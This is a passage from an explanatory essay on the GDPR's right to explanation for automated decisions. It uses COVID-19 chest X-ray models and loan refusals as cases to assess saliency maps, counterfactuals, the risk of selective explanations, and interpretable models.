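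Article 22 GDPR has not changed so far. The Commission's draft would rewrite it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a controller rely on a contract even where a human could have made the decision. Lenders would gain most from this, while the hospital would gain little because a contract is not a sufficient ground for decisions based on health data.

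The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the data protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). In Parliament, the GDPR and ePrivacy parts had attracted more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy group noyb analysed in its *Ranking* (2026). In mid-November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the X-ray patient's rights remain those in the existing regulation, as the Court has interpreted them.

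## Whether explanation methods work, and how later writers used the paper

The hospital can explain a diagnosis truthfully only if it knows which features of the X-ray its software relied on. The first COVID-19 image models showed how easily developers can be wrong about this.

### What radiologists saw in the early COVID-19 models

In *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images*, Hryniewska, Bombiński and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 studies of models that analysed lung images for COVID-19 and offered some form of explanation. Radiologists on the team examined the published saliency maps. One map highlighted the collarbones, shoulder blades and soft tissue outside the lungs. Another showed that the model had ignored the lesions a radiologist marked and relied on other parts of the lungs. A third highlighted the whole image, so nobody could tell which features mattered.

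The training data had several weaknesses. The median number of COVID-19 images was only 250. Five of the studies used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five, which included healthy lungs and pneumonia but no COVID-19. A network trained on these alongside COVID-19 images from adults could score well by telling adults from children. Hospitals also tend to X-ray very ill patients lying down, with the beam entering from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A network can learn to recognise that position instead of the disease.

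*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists patient position in COVID-19 detection among known "shortcuts", features that accompany a diagnosis in the data but are not signs of the disease. Its own experiments are about chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. On two large public X-ray collections, networks performed worse when the researchers left out the images with drains. A network that depends on drains mostly finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

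This supports what "Impossible Explanations?" says about correlation, and the example of the printed letter in the corner of the X-ray turns out to be fairly realistic. But the maps were also useful. A radiologist who doesn't understand neural networks can still see that a shoulder blade is the wrong place to look for COVID-19. However, few developers had consulted a radiologist, and Hryniewska and colleagues found that most of the studies printed colourful maps without assessing whether they made medical sense. Of the 12 studies published in journals, only two tested their model on a different database from the one used for training.

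A map is more useful for showing that a model is bad than for confirming that it is good. A sound model would produce a bright area inside the lungs, but so would a model that had learned that scans from one hospital are slightly darker.

### A chest X-ray system from 2026

Nicholas-Omoregbe, Shobayo and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Thoracic Radiographic Diagnosis*, tried to prevent such shortcuts. They blanked out everything except the lungs, made the ribs less visible, and gave the network three more versions of each image that bring out cloudy areas, blood vessels and texture. They used 21,165 X-rays, 3,616 of them from COVID-19 patients, and kept 15% for the final test.

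The system was 95.3% accurate and detected 454 of the 542 infected cases in the test, or 84%. Lowering the probability cut-off from 0.50 to 0.40 reduced missed cases from 88 to 59 but raised false alarms from 61 to 96. In the earlier example of a ward with 300 infected and 700 uninfected patients, the system would miss about 33 infections and wrongly flag about 26 people at the lower cut-off, while the authors' 2022 system would miss 45 and wrongly flag up to 7. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different images, but it gives no sign that newer methods have removed the hospital's need to choose between more missed infections and more false alarms.

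The researchers explained the results with Grad-CAM, a common way of making saliency maps, and measured how much of the highlighting fell inside the lungs. They then used simple rules to turn the measurements into sentences for clinicians. They report that the highlighting fell mainly on the lungs, but this is weak evidence of medical reasoning because they had removed almost everything else from the images before the network received them. The sentences only restate the measurement, so a patient would probably learn nothing new from being told that her result depended on her lungs.

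The images came from the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which Hryniewska and colleagues had already criticised for not labelling which images showed children and which showed adults, or stating the direction of the X-ray beam. Blanking out the background does not remove the differences between children's and adults' lungs. Nicholas-Omoregbe and colleagues leave tests at other hospitals and in clinical practice to future work, so their figures do not show how well the system would perform in those settings.

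### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A doctor could use a map to catch a wrong diagnosis if maps looked different when the model was wrong. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, a study of bone tumours, shows cases in which the model erred and its map missed the relevant areas, but these are selected examples. In a breast cancer study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI gave a woman with cancer a score of only 0.087, although the map overlapped her tumour. A doctor who checked only whether the map covered the suspicious spot would not have noticed the error. About 63% of the human readers got the case right.

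*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* describes a more basic check, in which researchers scramble the numbers that the model learned and make the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original can hardly have shown what the model had learned. Tests with people are rarer. The ultrasound review found ten studies in which experts or other readers assessed the explanations, and three that evaluated clinical usefulness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, which reviewed 14 studies, likewise concluded that rigorous validation and tests with readers "remain uncommon".

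Some of the existing tests have impressive results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heatmaps. They also read about 25% faster. However, they always read the images without the heatmaps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. A heatmap also shows where the model detects a possible tumour, which is useful as a second opinion even if it explains nothing about how the model works.

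*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what patients understand. In its experiment, 4,302 people recruited online classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, either alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved their performance. This counts against any general claim that lay people can't use explanations of medical AI, but the reports already put the findings into words, whereas the X-ray patient has only an image.

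Newer medical models that write their own explanations could close this gap, but those explanations may be misleading. A patient can easily understand "There is a cloudy patch in your lower left lung," but the patch may not be what led the model to its diagnosis. To check, someone would have to remove the patch from the image and see whether the diagnosis changed. The patient can't do that, and a well-written explanation may make her less likely to question it.

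### What legal experts made of loan explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied credit scoring, which was supposed to be the easier case. They asked people who know the GDPR well to judge explanations of refused loans. They contacted about thirty legal experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's software was right about 81.5% of the time. It had refused one customer correctly and another by mistake.

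Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the factors that mattered to the model overall. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of the individual decisions:

- a SHAP chart for the customer;
- a table of counterfactuals, made with a method called DiCE;
- a pair of rules, made with a method called LORE, one giving the basis for the refusal and the other what would have reversed it.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The overall chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help her contest the refusal, and one expert pointed out that she could use them to check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But the experts did not think the counterfactuals would let her verify whether the decision was lawful and fair. Views on the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

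State and colleagues could not say that any of the four complied with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended largely on whether an explanation helped the customer use her rights. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2025.

If lawyers struggle to understand explanations of a loan decision, a patient with a fever is unlikely to understand an explanation that relies on an altered X-ray. But the group was small and mostly academics, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The experts also judged something close to the raw output of the tools. They wanted plain text next to the charts, information about both the model and the individual case, and the reasons behind the decision. One called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". A bank could supply much of what was missing, so the findings are stronger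 evidence against the tools than against the idea of explaining a loan decision to a customer.

### When the explainer has something to lose

The experts in that study were told to assume that the bank was honest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the bank has reasons not to be. In a cooperative context, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but in an adversarial context the organisation explaining the decision would prefer that nobody challenge it.

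Their argument rests on the fact that a complex model has many possible post-hoc explanations for the same decision. The organisation chooses the method and its settings, and the recipient cannot tell why it chose them. For Anna's loan, LIME drew attention to her missed payment and SHAP to her short time in the job, so the bank could choose which to emphasise. Suppose the bank's network also marked down applicants from certain postcodes. The bank could truthfully tell Anna that a higher income would have got her the loan, and never mention the postcode. An outside examiner could confirm the statement about income without discovering what the bank had left out. An examiner with enough access to discover it would do better to test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

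Hamon and colleagues worry that a patient may not understand an honest explanation. Here the patient understands the explanation but is misled by it. Bordt and colleagues assume tabular data in their technical discussion, but an image gives the explainer at least as much choice, starting with how to group the pixels.

How well a hospital fits this description depends on when the patient asks for an explanation. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", giving the example of a company that develops skin cancer software with doctors. On the emergency ward, the hospital and the patient both want the right diagnosis. If the hospital sends her home with a false negative and she later claims compensation, their interests are opposed, and she may well not receive an explanation until then.

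The same objection applies to the risk assessment that "Impossible Explanations?" proposes, because the hospital would write it. An independent auditor who compared the software's diagnoses with laboratory results would be harder to mislead, but this check also has limits. Hryniewska and colleagues cite estimates that the standard laboratory test detected only about 70% of infections, so doctors might have to repeat it, and a single negative result would not have settled the patient's case.

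### Using only models that people can read

Some critics would avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of a black box cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. She concluded that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Tech Policy Press applies this argument to the law, claiming that a right to explanation is feasible only with such models. It accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but considers this less of a problem than it seems because there are other reasons to limit automated decisions.

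This position is attractive for loans, as the bank's original formula showed. With X-rays, it could mean missing more infections. If an interpretable model detected 80% of infected patients and the network 85%, the ward would miss 60 of its 300 cases instead of 45. Anyone who prefers the interpretable model has to think that being able to question a diagnosis justifies missing those 15 patients, or that it would lead doctors to find at least 15 more.

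But the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a model for detecting early diabetic eye disease. The model combines evidence from small patches of the image to reach its result, so it can show a doctor which patches counted most. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, graded images without AI, with the model's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus up to 12 marked patches. The title reports the benefit to screening, but comparing doctors with and without help does not show whether a black box would have been more accurate.

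It is also unclear whether the approach would work for COVID-19. Early diabetic eye disease shows up as tiny, separate spots, while COVID-19 often causes a haze across both lungs. The patches also show only where the evidence is, so the doctor has to work out what it consists of. Even so, six of the 14 studies in the mammography review used models designed to be interpretable, while five used post-hoc visual methods.

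### Legal reasons and machine causes

A more radical objection is that a right to explanation promises a justification, which machines cannot give. An official who refuses a benefit is expected to justify the refusal under a rule. A network's output has causes, such as its training data and the numbers it learned, but none of these is an argument that the decision was right. On this view, people may mistake a causal account for a justification and think an arbitrary decision was reasoned. Some of the legal experts whom State and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts, and one remarked that "explanation is not meant for lawfulness".

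The distinction is real, but legal questions are often about causes. A woman who suspects that a bank discriminated against her needs to know whether her sex changed the result, and she can learn this from a counterfactual. A diagnosis also needs different support from a legal decision. The patient wants to know whether the X-ray contains evidence of disease, and a cloudy patch in the lung is evidence whether a doctor or a network responds to it. The objection is therefore stronger for decisions that apply legal rules than for medical ones.

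Malgieri has some sympathy with it. In a separate 2021 article, he called for justification "beyond explanation", and "Impossible Explanations?" asks the hospital to justify its system under Article 5 of the GDPR. Even after the Court's 2025 judgment, opponents can still dispute the right's value or ask legislators to change it.

### How later work took up the paper

The authors' follow-up makes the most direct use of "Impossible Explanations?". It calls the 2021 conclusions preliminary and tries to strengthen them by working through the technical problems in two cases. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), a survey of explanation interfaces by other researchers, also cites the paper. The citation shows that the paper reached researchers who design explanations, but not that they accepted its legal argument.

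State and colleagues write on a very similar subject but do not cite the paper. The group's ideas reached their study through other works, since they cite several by Malgieri and a 2023 paper on explainable AI that Hamon and Junklewitz wrote with Panigutti and others.

Other writers made similar arguments without necessarily drawing on the paper. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, a survey from July 2021, called it evident that a black box without further explanation breaches the GDPR. It listed the data protection impact assessment as a separate duty, whereas Hamon and colleagues wanted the assessment to help make up for poor explanations. Bordt and colleagues, who presented their paper at the same conference a year after "Impossible Explanations?", also concluded that other mechanisms can often serve the law's aims better than explanations. They based this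 on the conflict of interest between the parties, which plays little part in the X-ray scenario.
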